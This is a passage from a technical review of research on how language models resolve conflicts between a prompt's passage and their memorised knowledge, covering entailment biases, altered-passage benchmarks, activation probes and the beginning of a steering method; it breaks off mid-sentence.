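To separate memory from inference, the researchers replaced the premise's predicate with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but the altered premise, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. The new predicate had to suit the same types of thing, here a person and a place, so that the sentence still made sense. The conclusion and whatever the model remembered about it stayed the same. A model that used the premise should have stopped affirming the entailment, so the researchers counted every "entailment" answer as a hallucination.

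GPT-3.5 affirmed a false entailment on 41.3% of the pairs whose conclusion it classed as attested and on 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 that the statements were hypothetical and that it should ignore whether they were true, the rates fell only to 39.0% and 17.6%, and the ratio stayed at 2.2.

A random premise sometimes entails the conclusion by chance. In a manual check, 86.6% of the altered pairs had no entailment, 9.6% had one, and 3.8% were undecidable. If these chance entailments were equally common among attested and other conclusions, they would make the bias look smaller, because they would add the same share of justified "entailment" answers to both groups. They would exaggerate the bias only if they were concentrated among the attested conclusions, which is possible because a very general conclusion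 is both easy to entail and likely to be familiar.

The published figures allow a rough worst case. GPT-3.5's precision, recall and rates of affirmation on the original pairs imply that it held about 74% of the conclusions to be attested. Suppose that every accidental entailment was among these and that GPT-3.5 affirmed them all. They would then make up 9.6/0.74, or 13%, of the attested pairs, and the error rate on the remaining ones would be

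(41.3 − 13.0) / (100 − 13.0) ≈ 32.5%

This is still 1.7 times the 18.8% for the other conclusions. Treating the undecidable pairs the same way lowers the ratio to about 1.5. The accidental entailments make the size of the bias uncertain, but they can't explain all of it.

### Placeholders and unfamiliar names

Another set of changes kept the predicates and replaced the names, which leaves the correct answer the same. One version used generic labels, so the pair "India exports tons of rice" and "India exports rice" became "location X exports tons of food Y" and "location X exports food Y". Other versions used real names chosen at random, either from the rarest 5% in a large collection of news text (Sloterdijk and oatmeal cookies) or from the most common 5% (Helsinki and Granny Smith). The table gives each model's recall, the share of true entailments it affirmed.

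| Names in the sentences | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Placeholders | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
| Random, rare | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Random, common | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

All three models missed more entailments without the original names, and with real names they did worse when the names were common. Precision, the share of "entailment" answers that were right, changed much less. McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names as an index to memorised statements. They also suggest that the more a model has read about something, the less able it is to draw new inferences about it.

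Attestation bias may be enough to explain the difference between common and rare names. Having trained on a lot of text about Helsinki could make a model less likely to accept that the city exports apples, whereas it has seen too little about Sloterdijk for the same effect. The difference is also less reliable than it appears in the table. On RTE-1, an older test with longer and more varied sentences, LLaMA's recall was nine points lower with common names than with rare ones, but GPT-3.5's was only two points lower and PaLM's only half a point, or about two of the test's roughly 400 true entailments.

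The researchers also used placeholders to test relative frequency bias more cleanly, because a model can't remember anything about "location X". GPT-3.5 judged only two of the generic conclusions to be attested. With random premises and placeholders together, LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times more likely to affirm a false entailment when the premise's predicate was rarer than the conclusion's. Accidental entailments are a bigger problem for this result, because a random premise is most likely to entail the conclusion when it is specific and the conclusion is general, and a model using the frequency shortcut would affirm those same pairs. Some of the measured bias may therefore be correct inference.

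### Scores when a shortcut gives the wrong answer

On the original pairs, either shortcut sometimes gives the right answer. For example, "Google owns YouTube" is attested and follows from "Google bought YouTube". When the sentences are reversed, the conclusion "Google bought YouTube" is also attested, but it doesn't follow from "Google owns YouTube". McKenna and colleagues scored these two kinds of pair separately, on a scale where guessing gets 0 and a perfect classifier gets 100.

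| Model | Names | Attestation suggests the right answer | Attestation suggests the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | Original | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | Placeholders | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Placeholders | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | Original | 79.1 | 31.5 |
| PaLM-540B | Placeholders | 58.1 | 46.6 |

Attestation bias points to the wrong answer on 44% to 47% of the pairs, depending on the model. Placeholders narrow the gap by raising the lower scores and reducing the higher ones, because they remove misleading memories as well as helpful ones. The frequency shortcut has a smaller effect. Scores fell by about 10 points on pairs where it pointed to the wrong answer, or about 16 points with placeholders.

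The bias also varies with the material. On RTE-1, attestation lowered GPT-3.5's score by 37 points but PaLM's by fewer than four. The researchers attribute both biases to initial training, because LLaMA and PaLM had received no tuning after it. This inference is reasonable, and GPT-3.5's results imply that its later tuning did not remove the biases.

In an appendix, McKenna and colleagues tested GPT-4 and scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4 scored 85.1 when attestation suggested the right answer and 67.6 when it didn't. Guessing could score at most 70.3 on the first group and 62.0 on the second, which accounts for nearly half of the 17.5-point drop. GPT-4's lead over guessing shrank from 14.8 points to 5.6. For the frequency shortcut, its lead shrank from 7.9 points to 3.0. This evidence is weaker than that from the main experiments because GPT-4 saw no solved examples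 and a vote among the other three models decided which conclusions counted as attested.

The researchers describe how the same fault could affect someone who uses a language model to consult a company's staff rulebook. The rulebook is the premise, and the model may affirm a rule it learned from other texts in training, even though the rulebook does not contain it.

### Making use of attestation bias

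Steedman's group later tried to exploit attestation bias instead of removing it. In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that the bias does little harm when the premise is true. If a true premise entails the conclusion, the conclusion is also true, so a model that only checks whether the conclusion is true will get the right answer.

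One of their examples is "If lions are fed on hay, then lions eat hay". The entailment is valid, but a biased model rejects it because lions don't eat hay. They first ask the model what types of thing the sentence mentions. The model then generates roughly ten true premises with the same predicate and other things of the same types, such as horses in place of lions. It scores each new pair of premise and conclusion, and the average score becomes the answer to the original question.

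On Levy/Holt, the method raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 23.9 to 35.5 and Llama3-70B's from 36.7 to 50.9. With a single substitute premise, the scores were 31.2 and 41.9. When asked directly, without solved examples, both models had scored above 80 on pairs where attestation suggested the right answer and almost exactly zero on pairs where it suggested the wrong one. The method raised the scores on the second group to 10.0 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 23.8 for Llama3-70B. It also lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on the first group by 26 points, which accounts for most of the narrowing of the gap between that model's two scores.

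Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method supports only a statistical guess, because a conclusion can be true in ten cases without following from the premise. A model asked whether owning a company entails having bought it may well offer Facebook and Instagram or Disney and Pixar as examples. In both cases the owner did buy the company, so the examples support the wrong answer. The method also made relative frequency bias worse, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the models' choice of popular examples.

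### Altered passages that read naturally

Question-answering tests use a whole passage in place of the premise, so the quality of the passage matters. NQ-Swap changes only the answer, and the surrounding words can reveal the change. *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage that names Patrick Denham as the founder of Victoria's Secret, instead of Roy Raymond, but still calls the founder's wife Gaye Raymond. Giwon Hong, who also led the leaderboard paper, wrote *Why So Gullible?* with co-authors in the United States and South Korea.

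Their alternative is Macnoise, a set of passages that GPT-4 rewrote. They instructed GPT-4 to keep the question answerable and the length about the same, and to make sure the passage no longer supported the original answer. It could replace names, negate sentences or rewrite the passage. In a manual check of passages for 64 questions, 27.5% of the entity swaps clashed with the surrounding text, but none of GPT-4's rewrites did. Almost half of the rewrites made small local edits, and about a fifth changed most of the passage.

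Hong, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five retrieved documents per question and altered some of them. With unaltered documents, it answered 50.4% of a sample of 256 questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 22.7% when 35% of the documents had swapped entities, and to 16.0% when GPT-4 had rewritten the same share. Both scores were below the 32.0% that GPT-3.5 achieved with no documents.

GPT-3.5 was also poor at finding the altered documents. When 35% of the documents were altered, it flagged about half of the altered ones, and only 37.9% of the documents it flagged were altered. Flagging half of all the documents at random would have done nearly as well. The researchers trained a small classifier for this task, which found 69.3% of the altered documents, and 96.3% of the documents it flagged were altered. Adding the classifier's predictions to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 16.0%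 to 21.5%.

### How often models follow the passage

Zhao and colleagues used NQ-Swap and Macnoise to measure how often three open models follow the passage or their memory, before trying to steer them. Each prompt included three solved examples in which the passage agreed with the model's memory, so the examples showed the format without favouring either source. The table gives the models' exact-match rates, and the remainder and memorisation ratio calculated from them.

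| Model | Test | Passage's answer | Remembered answer | Neither | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | NQ-Swap | 42.69% | 26.63% | 30.7% | 38% |
| Llama3-8B | Macnoise | 69.36% | 18.96% | 11.7% | 21% |
| Llama2-7B | NQ-Swap | 41.67% | 22.23% | 36.1% | 35% |
| Llama2-7B | Macnoise | 62.38% | 22.37% | 15.3% | 26% |
| Gemma2-9B | NQ-Swap | 45.96% | 26.32% | 27.7% | 36% |
| Gemma2-9B | Macnoise | 59.25% | 17.06% | 23.7% | 22% |

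All three models gave the passage's answer more often than the remembered one, and more often on Macnoise than on NQ-Swap. For the two Llama models, most of that increase came from a drop in "neither" answers. Llama2-7B gave the remembered answer equally often on both tests, so natural passages seem to have helped it extract an answer, with little sign that they made it rely less on memory. For Gemma2-9B, most of the increase came from a nine-point drop in remembered answers, while "neither" answers fell by only four points.

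The rates are not very precise. Llama3-8B's rate of 42.69% has a standard deviation of 8.4 points across five sets of solved examples. The "neither" column may also include correct answers worded differently from the reference.

### Why ConflictBank's figures are lower

Zhao and colleagues cite the ConflictBank benchmark as evidence that most language models choose memory in fewer than 10% of cases. That looks inconsistent with their own experiments, where models chose memory in 17% to 27% of cases. The difference is larger on the measure ConflictBank uses, the memorisation ratio, which is 38% for Llama3-8B on NQ-Swap.

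In *ConflictBank*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe their results more cautiously. All twelve models had ratios below 50% when the prompt contained only a contradicting passage. Llama2-70B's ratios were 9.45% for misinformation, 7.77% for conflicts over time and 3.73% for conflicts of meaning.

Part of the explanation is what counts as a conflict. ConflictBank's misinformation items use passages that support a false claim. Its items about time place a changed fact in the future, such as Elon Musk running Google in 2035. Its items about meaning describe a namesake, such as another Elon Musk who studied at a different university. A passage about a namesake need not contradict anything the model learned about the famous man, so a ratio of 3.73% on these items is weak evidence that a model follows false text too readily.

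The answer format also differs. ConflictBank offers four lettered options and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues' models had to write the answer in the right words. Su and colleagues also kept only questions that a model could answer correctly both with and without supporting evidence. The language model Llama-3-70B wrote ConflictBank's passages, so they resemble Macnoise's more than NQ-Swap's, and the ratios on Macnoise are closer to ConflictBank's.

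When Su and colleagues added a second passage that supported the remembered answer, the result reversed, with every model's ratio rising above 50%. They call this confirmation bias, but the prompt then contains evidence for both answers, and it is often sensible to prefer the one that agrees with prior knowledge. The ratio also depended on the order of the passages. With the contradicting passage last, it was 56.44% for Llama2-7B and 38.97% for Llama2-70B.

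### Coherence, familiarity and size

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested the effect of coherent text on 31 open models, including the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. In their basic prompt, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland. Replacing a bare false statement like this one with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points and a maximum of 57. This is the best-supported result in their paper, and it agrees with the difference between NQ-Swap and Macnoise.

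How well a model knows the fact also matters. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) reports memorisation ratios of 7.2% and 9.8% for two FLAN-T5 models on Natural Questions when their memory was correct, and 1.3% and 2.8% when it was wrong. These models could answer few of the questions unaided, so it isn't surprising that they followed the passage. According to *Task Matters*, *Tug-of-War* also found that stronger models were overconfident in their wrong memories.

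Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested three commercial models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and two open ones (DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) on 450 questions, grouped by Wikipedia page views into obscure, middling and popular. Each question came with a one-sentence document that contradicted the right answer. With nothing else in the prompt, Claude followed the document 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Popularity made almost no difference for these two.

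A question's popularity did make a difference when the model's own earlier answer was already in the conversation before the contradicting document arrived. Claude followed the document on 95.3% of obscure questions and 71.7% of popular ones, and GPT-5.5 on 94.6% and 71.0%. Llama's rate fell from 84.6% on obscure questions to 53.8% on popular ones, while Gemini's hardly changed. Telling Claude or GPT-5.5 in a single message what it had said before had much less effect.

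In the single-message version, GPT-5.5 followed the document on 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly unaided, and Claude did so on 93.2%. Gaps in the models' knowledge therefore do not explain the high rates, although their unaided accuracy ranged from 40% to 62%. Llama followed the document on 56.6% of the questions it had answered correctly and 83.0% of those it had answered incorrectly, so correct memories were harder to override, at least for this model.

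Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar effect of familiarity in only 17 of their 31 models, and none in Qwen3-32B, the largest. Qwen3 was trained on far more text than the older models, so it may have learned even obscure capitals well.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models rely more on memory. They did in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, and on familiar questions in Longpre and colleagues' 2021 experiments. In ConflictBank's tests with two passages, larger models relied on memory less. Small models complicate the comparison because some could not name the author of any book in the test, even without a conflict, and a model with no memory of a fact will appear to follow the text over its memory.

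### The task and the wording

Most of these experiments don't specify which source the model should rely on. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze gave models the same conflicts with different instructions. Some prompts required the model to answer from the passage alone, and others from its own knowledge. The contradicting passages could be plausible or implausible. For a question about what caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the cause given in a plausible passage might be the planet's gravity, and in an implausible one, a dance party.

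GPT-5.2 sometimes relied on the passage when it had to use its own knowledge, and on its own knowledge when it had to use the passage. In the first task, its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. In the second, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with agreement. When the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage, conflict made little difference to any of the models. How often a model follows the text therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

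The commercial models Jeripity Venkata tested were much better at ignoring a document. On 100 of the questions, all five models always followed the document when told to use only that. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed it in 6.1% of cases, Claude in 7.6% and Gemini in 11.8%, compared with 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek.

The difference from GPT-5.2 probably comes more from the materials than from the newer model. Jeripity Venkata used a single bare sentence to contradict a settled fact, such as who directed a film. Sun, Bai and Dredze used questions on which real sources disagree, with passages that argue for one of the answers. A model swayed by such a passage still fails to follow the instruction, but the mistake is more understandable than getting a film's director wrong.

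Wording that seems incidental can affect a model's answer as much as an instruction. After the false statement about a capital, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered answer 0% of the time when the prompt continued with a plain question, but 95% of the time when it continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. Fouilhé and colleagues used raw text rather than the chat format that developers tune such models to use, so ordinary users may see smaller differences. Even so, a single prompt can't establish whether a model generally follows the text or its memory.

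Conflicts also affect models that grade other models, and a grader affected in this way will underrate a model that faithfully reports a false source. Sun, Bai and Dredze describe a passage that recommends motor oil for toothache. A model correctly reported this advice, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

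The only commercial systems released since 2025 in this section's results are GPT-5.2 and the five models Jeripity Venkata tested. All of them are older than the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models on the late-2026 leaderboards. Fouilhé and colleagues tested recent open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The entailment experiments include no model newer than Llama3-70B, from 2024, so it is unclear how strong attestation bias is in current models.

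## Reading signs of conflict from a model's internal activations

A model's answer can reveal whether it followed the passage or its memory, but not whether the disagreement between them changed anything inside the model. In their 2024 workshop study, Zhao and colleagues looked for such a change in the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. Their aim was partly practical, since earlier methods of detecting conflicts had a model examine the passage sentence by sentence, which is slow. A model computes its activations anyway, so a detector that reads them adds almost no computing time and could let a system warn the user before the model answers.

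### The data and the probe

Each item in the study has five parts:

(q, e_M, e_C, a_M, a_C)

Here q is a question and a_M is the model's remembered answer. As in other studies, this is the answer the model gives without a passage. The passage e_M supports a_M, and the passage e_C supports a conflicting answer, a_C. In the First World War example, a_M is Germany and a_C is Taiwan. Every prompt included the same three solved examples.

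They then paired each question with e_M in one prompt and with e_C in another. A probe had to work out from the model's activations which kind of passage the prompt contained. The probe was a logistic regression:

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(xW), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The activation x is a list of numbers (4,096 for a hidden state in Llama3-8B). W holds one weight for each number, and y = 1 means that there is a conflict. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. A classifier this simple can compute very little, so if it detects conflicts accurately, that suggests the activations already hold the information in an accessible form.

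Training minimised

−log P(y = yᵢ) + λ‖W‖₁

where yᵢ is the correct label, ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and λ is 0.0003. The second term pushes unhelpful weights towards zero, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. The researchers trained each probe 20 times with different random seeds and kept the test questions out of the training set.

The researchers trained the probes on activations at the last token of the prompt. The model starts its answer from that position, so anything that tips it towards "Germany" or "Taiwan" must have reached that position by the last layer. The model also hasn't written any of its answer yet, so a probe can't simply pick up the answer from the text. At each layer, the researchers trained separate probes on the hidden state, the attention output and the MLP output, which makes 96 probes for a model with 32 layers.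 Comparing the three can suggest whether a layer adds information about the conflict or only passes on what earlier layers added.

### Where the signal appears

For Llama3-8B on NQ-Swap, the probes' accuracy was at chance in the early layers. It rose from about layer 8, peaked at about 90% near layer 14, then fell slightly towards the last layer. After layer 14, probes on the attention and MLP outputs were much less accurate than probes on the hidden state. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these blocks add no further information about the conflict, while the hidden state retains the information already in it.

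Their appendices report the same trend for Llama2-7B on NQ-Swap, Macnoise and ConflictQA, with a peak around layers 13 and 14. In the later steering paper, Zhao and colleagues also found that the signal for Gemma2-9B on NQ-Swap rose towards the middle layers.

The poor results in early layers are harder to interpret, because the passage's content may not have reached the last token yet. Activations at the word "Taiwan" could already reflect the conflict in those layers, and these probes would miss it. The penalty on large weights may also have worsened the early probes' results, because activations tend to be smaller in early layers and a probe needs larger weights to use them.

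### Predicting which source the model will use

Zhao and colleagues also used probes to predict which answer the model would choose. They included only prompts with a conflicting passage and sorted them by whether the model answered a_C or a_M. The probes' performance improved gradually from the first layer to about layer 16 for Llama3-8B on NQ-Swap. It peaked at around layer 17 for Llama2-7B on NQ-Swap and for both models on Macnoise.

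Chance accuracy may be above 50% on this task, because the models followed the passage more often than their memory. At the rates in the steering paper, always predicting that Llama3-8B will follow the passage would be right for 62% of the usable NQ-Swap prompts and 79% of those from Macnoise. The researchers also report AUROC, which does not reward a probe for always predicting the more common class.

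Sorting answers into two groups leaves out those that repeat the passage's claim but object to it. This probably matters little for models of this size. *Cited but Unused* (2026) looked for answers that gave both values and objected to the source, and found none from models below 7 billion parameters and only one at 7 billion. But such answers made up a quarter of the records for Qwen2.5-14B, so a probe study of larger models would need a separate category for them.

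### Whether detection comes before choice

The conflict signal peaks at layer 13 or 14, and the source signal peaks at about layer 16. From this, Zhao and colleagues infer that the model selects a source after it detects the conflict, which is plausible, but the two peaks don't establish that order.

A peak marks the layer where a linear classifier best decodes a property, which may not be the layer where the model computes it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear probe can decode it. The model could settle on a source at an earlier layer, in a form that only a more complex probe would detect. The source probes also improved starting from the first layer, so the two signals grew together through most of the network.

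A gap of two layers might also come from differences in the training data. The conflict probes were trained on two prompts per question, split equally between the classes. The source probes were trained only on the prompts with conflicting passages, excluding the roughly 30% where Llama3-8B gave neither answer, and their classes were unequal in size.

Even if the conflict signal comes first, the model may not use it. A model could answer "Taiwan" by copying the name from the passage, without comparing it with anything. To test for a causal link, researchers would have to change only the conflict signal at layer 14 and see whether the answer changed. The steering experiments instead edit features selected for their association with the choice of source.

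### More concentrated activations

Zhao and colleagues also compared the overall shape of the hidden states when the model followed the passage and when it followed its memory. They call the difference skewness, which in statistics usually means asymmetry, but their three measures capture how much of a vector's size is concentrated in a few of its numbers. The table gives the usual forms of the measures and applies them to two small vectors.

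| Measure | Formula for a vector of d numbers | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (2, −2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [mean of (xᵢ − μ)²]² | 1 | 2 |
| Hoyer | (√d − L1/L2) / (√d − 1) | 0 | 0.59 |
| Gini | Σ (2i − d − 1) s₍ᵢ₎ / (d Σ s₍ᵢ₎) | 0 | 0.5 |

In these formulas, μ is the mean of the numbers, L1 is the sum of their absolute values, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. The values s₍ᵢ₎ are the absolute values in ascending order. For the second vector, L1 is 4 and L2 is √8, or 2.83, so the Hoyer index is (2 − 1.41)/(2 − 1), or 0.59. Both vectors are symmetrical and have the same L1, but the second has half as many nonzero numbers, and all three measures are higher for it.

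When Llama3-8B followed the passage on NQ-Swap, its hidden states were significantly more concentrated between layers 20 and 30. Llama2-7B showed the same pattern from layer 17. The pattern also appeared in both models on Macnoise and in Llama2-7B on ConflictQA. The attention and MLP outputs did not show it.

The researchers found no significant difference in the L1 or L2 norm between answers from the passage and answers from memory. This limits how large the effect can be, because the Hoyer index depends only on L1, L2 and the length of the vector. The ratio of L1 to L2 can differ consistently even when neither norm does, but probably only by little compared with how much the norms vary between prompts.

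Zhao and colleagues present the pattern as a basis for predicting the model's behaviour, but in Llama3-8B it appears after layer 16, and the source probe already works best at layer 16, so its accuracy there must come from something else. They leave the cause of the concentration to future work. It may reflect the questions, since the prompts where a model follows the passage contain different questions from those where it follows its memory. If a model relies on its memory mainly for familiar subjects, the activations might differ because of that familiarity. The conflict probes avoid this problem because every question appears with both kinds of passage.

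### An edited passage or a clash with memory

The conflict probes have a different weakness. In NQ-Swap, software replaced the answer in every conflicting passage and left the supporting passages unchanged. A probe that detected edited text would therefore score just as well as one that detected a conflict with the model's memory. For example, the altered passage about the founder of Victoria's Secret contains mismatched surnames, which a reader could notice without having heard of the company.

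The probe cannot rely on the question alone because each question appears in both classes, and it cannot succeed by memorising particular items because the test questions are separate. Neither precaution removes the difference between edited and unedited passages. The results on the other two datasets are more informative. GPT-4 wrote Macnoise's conflicting passages, so they lack the clumsy substitutions, but a probe might still recognise GPT-4's style. The small classifier from Hong, Kim and colleagues could find most of the altered documents without reading GPT-3.5's activations.

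ConflictQA is a better test because neither class consists of edited text. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), which introduced the dataset, describes giving ChatGPT a false answer, such as Jeff Dean instead of Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of DeepMind, and having it write supporting evidence from scratch. A language model also generates the passages that support the remembered answer. The conflict signal still appeared in Llama2-7B and peaked in the same layers. This is the best evidence in the Edinburgh study that the probes detect more than editing, but it comes from one model, and invented evidence may differ in tone from evidence for something true.

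The probes might also be measuring relevance. *END* (2025), a paper on filtering out unhelpful text, reports that a linear probe at layer 15 can separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones. That layer is very close to where the conflict signal peaks. A passage about Taiwan declaring war may also look less relevant to a question about the First World War than the original passage does.

Testing on questions that the model gets wrong would settle whether a probe detects conflict or editing. Suppose a model answers from memory that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A genuine passage naming Canberra contradicts that memory, and an edited passage naming Sydney agrees with it. A probe that detects conflict should flag the genuine passage, and one that detects editing should flag the edited passage. A simpler check would use questions on which the model has no stable answer. There would be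 no memory to contradict, so a conflict probe should do no better than chance.

Both tests require a reliable record of what the model remembers. The workshop study takes one greedy answer per question, which could be a guess. *Task Matters* counts an answer as the model's belief only if the model gives it under every wording of the prompt and rejects the alternatives.

A classifier that uses only the text would also help, by showing how much of the 90% depends on the activations. Kazei (2026) used this kind of control in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* when predicting, from the last token of the prompt, whether a small model would answer correctly. For Qwen3-1.7B, a probe of the hidden state beat the best classifier based on the prompt's features by only 2.4 percentage points, which was within the noise. The advantage was larger when predicting whether a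 model would refuse or answer wrongly, at 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B.

Kazei also tested whether probes for correct answers worked on other datasets without retraining. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common class, while the probes for the other two models collapsed. Similarly, training a conflict probe on NQ-Swap and testing it on ConflictQA would make it harder for the probe to succeed by recognising one dataset's style of alteration.

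### Source prediction in other studies

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, avoided the problem of edited passages by making every prompt contradict the model's memory. A typical prompt states that Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan, then begins the same sentence again for the model to complete. The model assigned the false answer a very low probability, and the probe had to predict whether the model would repeat it.

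The researchers sorted the facts into eight groups, such as geography, religion and media. They trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, with equal numbers of both outcomes so that guessing would score 50%. The best probe reached 87%, at layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B, using the token that expresses the relation ("is a citizen of") in the unfinished sentence. Probes could predict the outcome to some extent from the false answer onwards, which supports looking at earlier tokens as well as the last one. The exact figures are unstable, since accuracy varied between balanced samples with a standard deviation of up to 11 points.

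As a control, Tighidet and colleagues probed the first token of the prompt, before any false information, and accuracy stayed at about 50%. They treat this as a check on whether the subject alone predicts the outcome. The check is weak for names of several tokens, because "Newport" is only part of "Newport County A.F.C." In their data, the models also relied on their memory more often for subjects that were common in a large collection of training text, so a probe could be detecting how familiar a subject is. The researchers say that their results show correlation and do not explain how a model selects a source.

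A probe that works on one task may fail on another. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, trained source probes on questions about capital cities and Olympic winners, then tested them on programming tasks. In these tasks the prompt falsely stated, for example, that a function in the model's own solution was deprecated, meaning it should no longer be used. The probes did very well on the kind of task they were trained on, but across tasks their accuracy was close to 50% at most layers, except in Llama3-8B, where it peaked at 80.65% in layers 18 to 21.

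The paper's abstract gives that figure as the accuracy of detecting knowledge conflicts, but the probe predicted which source the model used. The figure is also the best result across many layers and three model sizes. Still, a peak that high is unlikely to be due to chance, so the larger model may represent its choice of source in a partly general way.

### Conflicts between passages

Probes can also detect disagreement between passages in the same prompt. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticised entity swaps for producing shallow contradictions and built a dataset with six kinds of conflict. For each kind, they trained a logistic regression at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell conflicting prompts from consistent ones. For most kinds, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle or late layers.

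Conflicts over time and ambiguities over who or what a name refers to became readable at earlier layers than misinformation and errors of reasoning. The researchers attribute the early signals to explicit markers in the text, such as dates. Conflict therefore doesn't become readable at the same layer in every case, and a peak at layer 14 may be specific to the kind of contradiction in the Edinburgh data.

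A detectable conflict signal also did little to help the model answer correctly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right on 19.5% of the temporal conflicts, the lowest of its three accuracy scores, although the probes detected these conflicts earliest. Yang and colleagues also compare prompts with different texts, so their probes may partly be detecting differences in wording.

A single reading of a model's activations at the end of the prompt may come too soon if the model reasons at length before it answers. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe that checks every token as the model writes and identifies which of three kinds of conflict, if any, is active. Tokens that show a conflict are rare, so training gives them extra weight to keep the probe from always predicting no conflict.

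### Neurons that restrain copying

Disabling a component can provide causal evidence, which a probe cannot. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied entropy neurons, which affect how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens but have little effect on their ranking. They selected 12 of the 8,192 neurons in the last layer's MLP of Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, fixed each one at its average value, and compared the results with those for 100 random sets of 12 other neurons.

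Disabling the entropy neurons made Phi-1.5 copy from the prompt slightly more often. Among prompts where its answer had matched neither source, 2.5% switched to the false answer in the text, compared with 0.3% when random sets of neurons were disabled. Among prompts where it had answered from memory, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2%. The total number of changes was at about the 99th percentile of the random sets in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only at about the 91st in Mistral-7B and the 92nd in Pythia-1.4B. The neurons seem to restrain copying, as Tighidet and colleagues conclude, but they account for very little of a model's choice between sources.

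The result does bear on the order of detection and choice. If changes in the last layer can still change which source an answer comes from, the middle layers have not completely settled that choice. *Where Knowledge Collides* found that conflicts within a model's own memory often arise and are resolved in the final layers. It also found no universal circuit for handling these conflicts, and its interventions worked much less well on real conflicts than on synthetic ones.

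### Disputed and changing facts

NQ-Swap treats a model's memory as a single answer, which is reasonable for a fixed fact, such as who founded a company, but less so for one that changes, such as who holds an office. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared about 2,500 static facts with a similar number that change over time and 694 that people dispute in *DYNAMICQA*. They identified changing facts by the number of edits on Wikidata, a public database, and disputed facts by Wikipedia edits that other editors reversed.

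The researchers sampled several answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, rather than probing activations. They used the spread across these groups, called semantic entropy, as a sign of conflict within the model's memory. They then added a passage and measured how much the distribution of answers shifted. The shift was largest for static facts, and semantic entropy alone did not predict its size.

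Augenstein (2025), one of the researchers, calls this counterintuitive in the lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, because changing facts most need updating from a passage. Changing facts also complicate the labels for a conflict probe. If a model has learned the names of three successive prime ministers, a passage naming one of them agrees with part of its memory and contradicts the rest.

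Augenstein also reports that conflicts are rare in the evidence that search systems retrieve, and that synthetic datasets exaggerate their effect. This rarity would make a conflict detector much less useful than its accuracy suggests. For example, if 5% of passages contradicted the model's memory and a probe correctly classified 90% of both conflicting and agreeing passages, it would correctly flag 45 out of 1,000 passages and wrongly flag 95. About two thirds of its warnings would be false alarms.

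## Changing which source a model uses: the SpARE method

In their steering paper, Zhao and colleagues edited a model's activations, which probes only read. When a passage contradicted the model's memory, they changed the hidden state to make the model answer from either the passage or memory, as they chose. Their method, SpARE (sparse auto-encoder-based representation engineering), requires no retraining.

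Each number in a hidden state helps to represent many unrelated things, so editing the state directly to favour the passage may also disturb other parts of the answer. SpARE works with the features of a sparse autoencoder instead.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature is a direction, meaning a vector as long as the hidden state, and ideally it corresponds to one recognisable property. An encoder computes how active each feature is:

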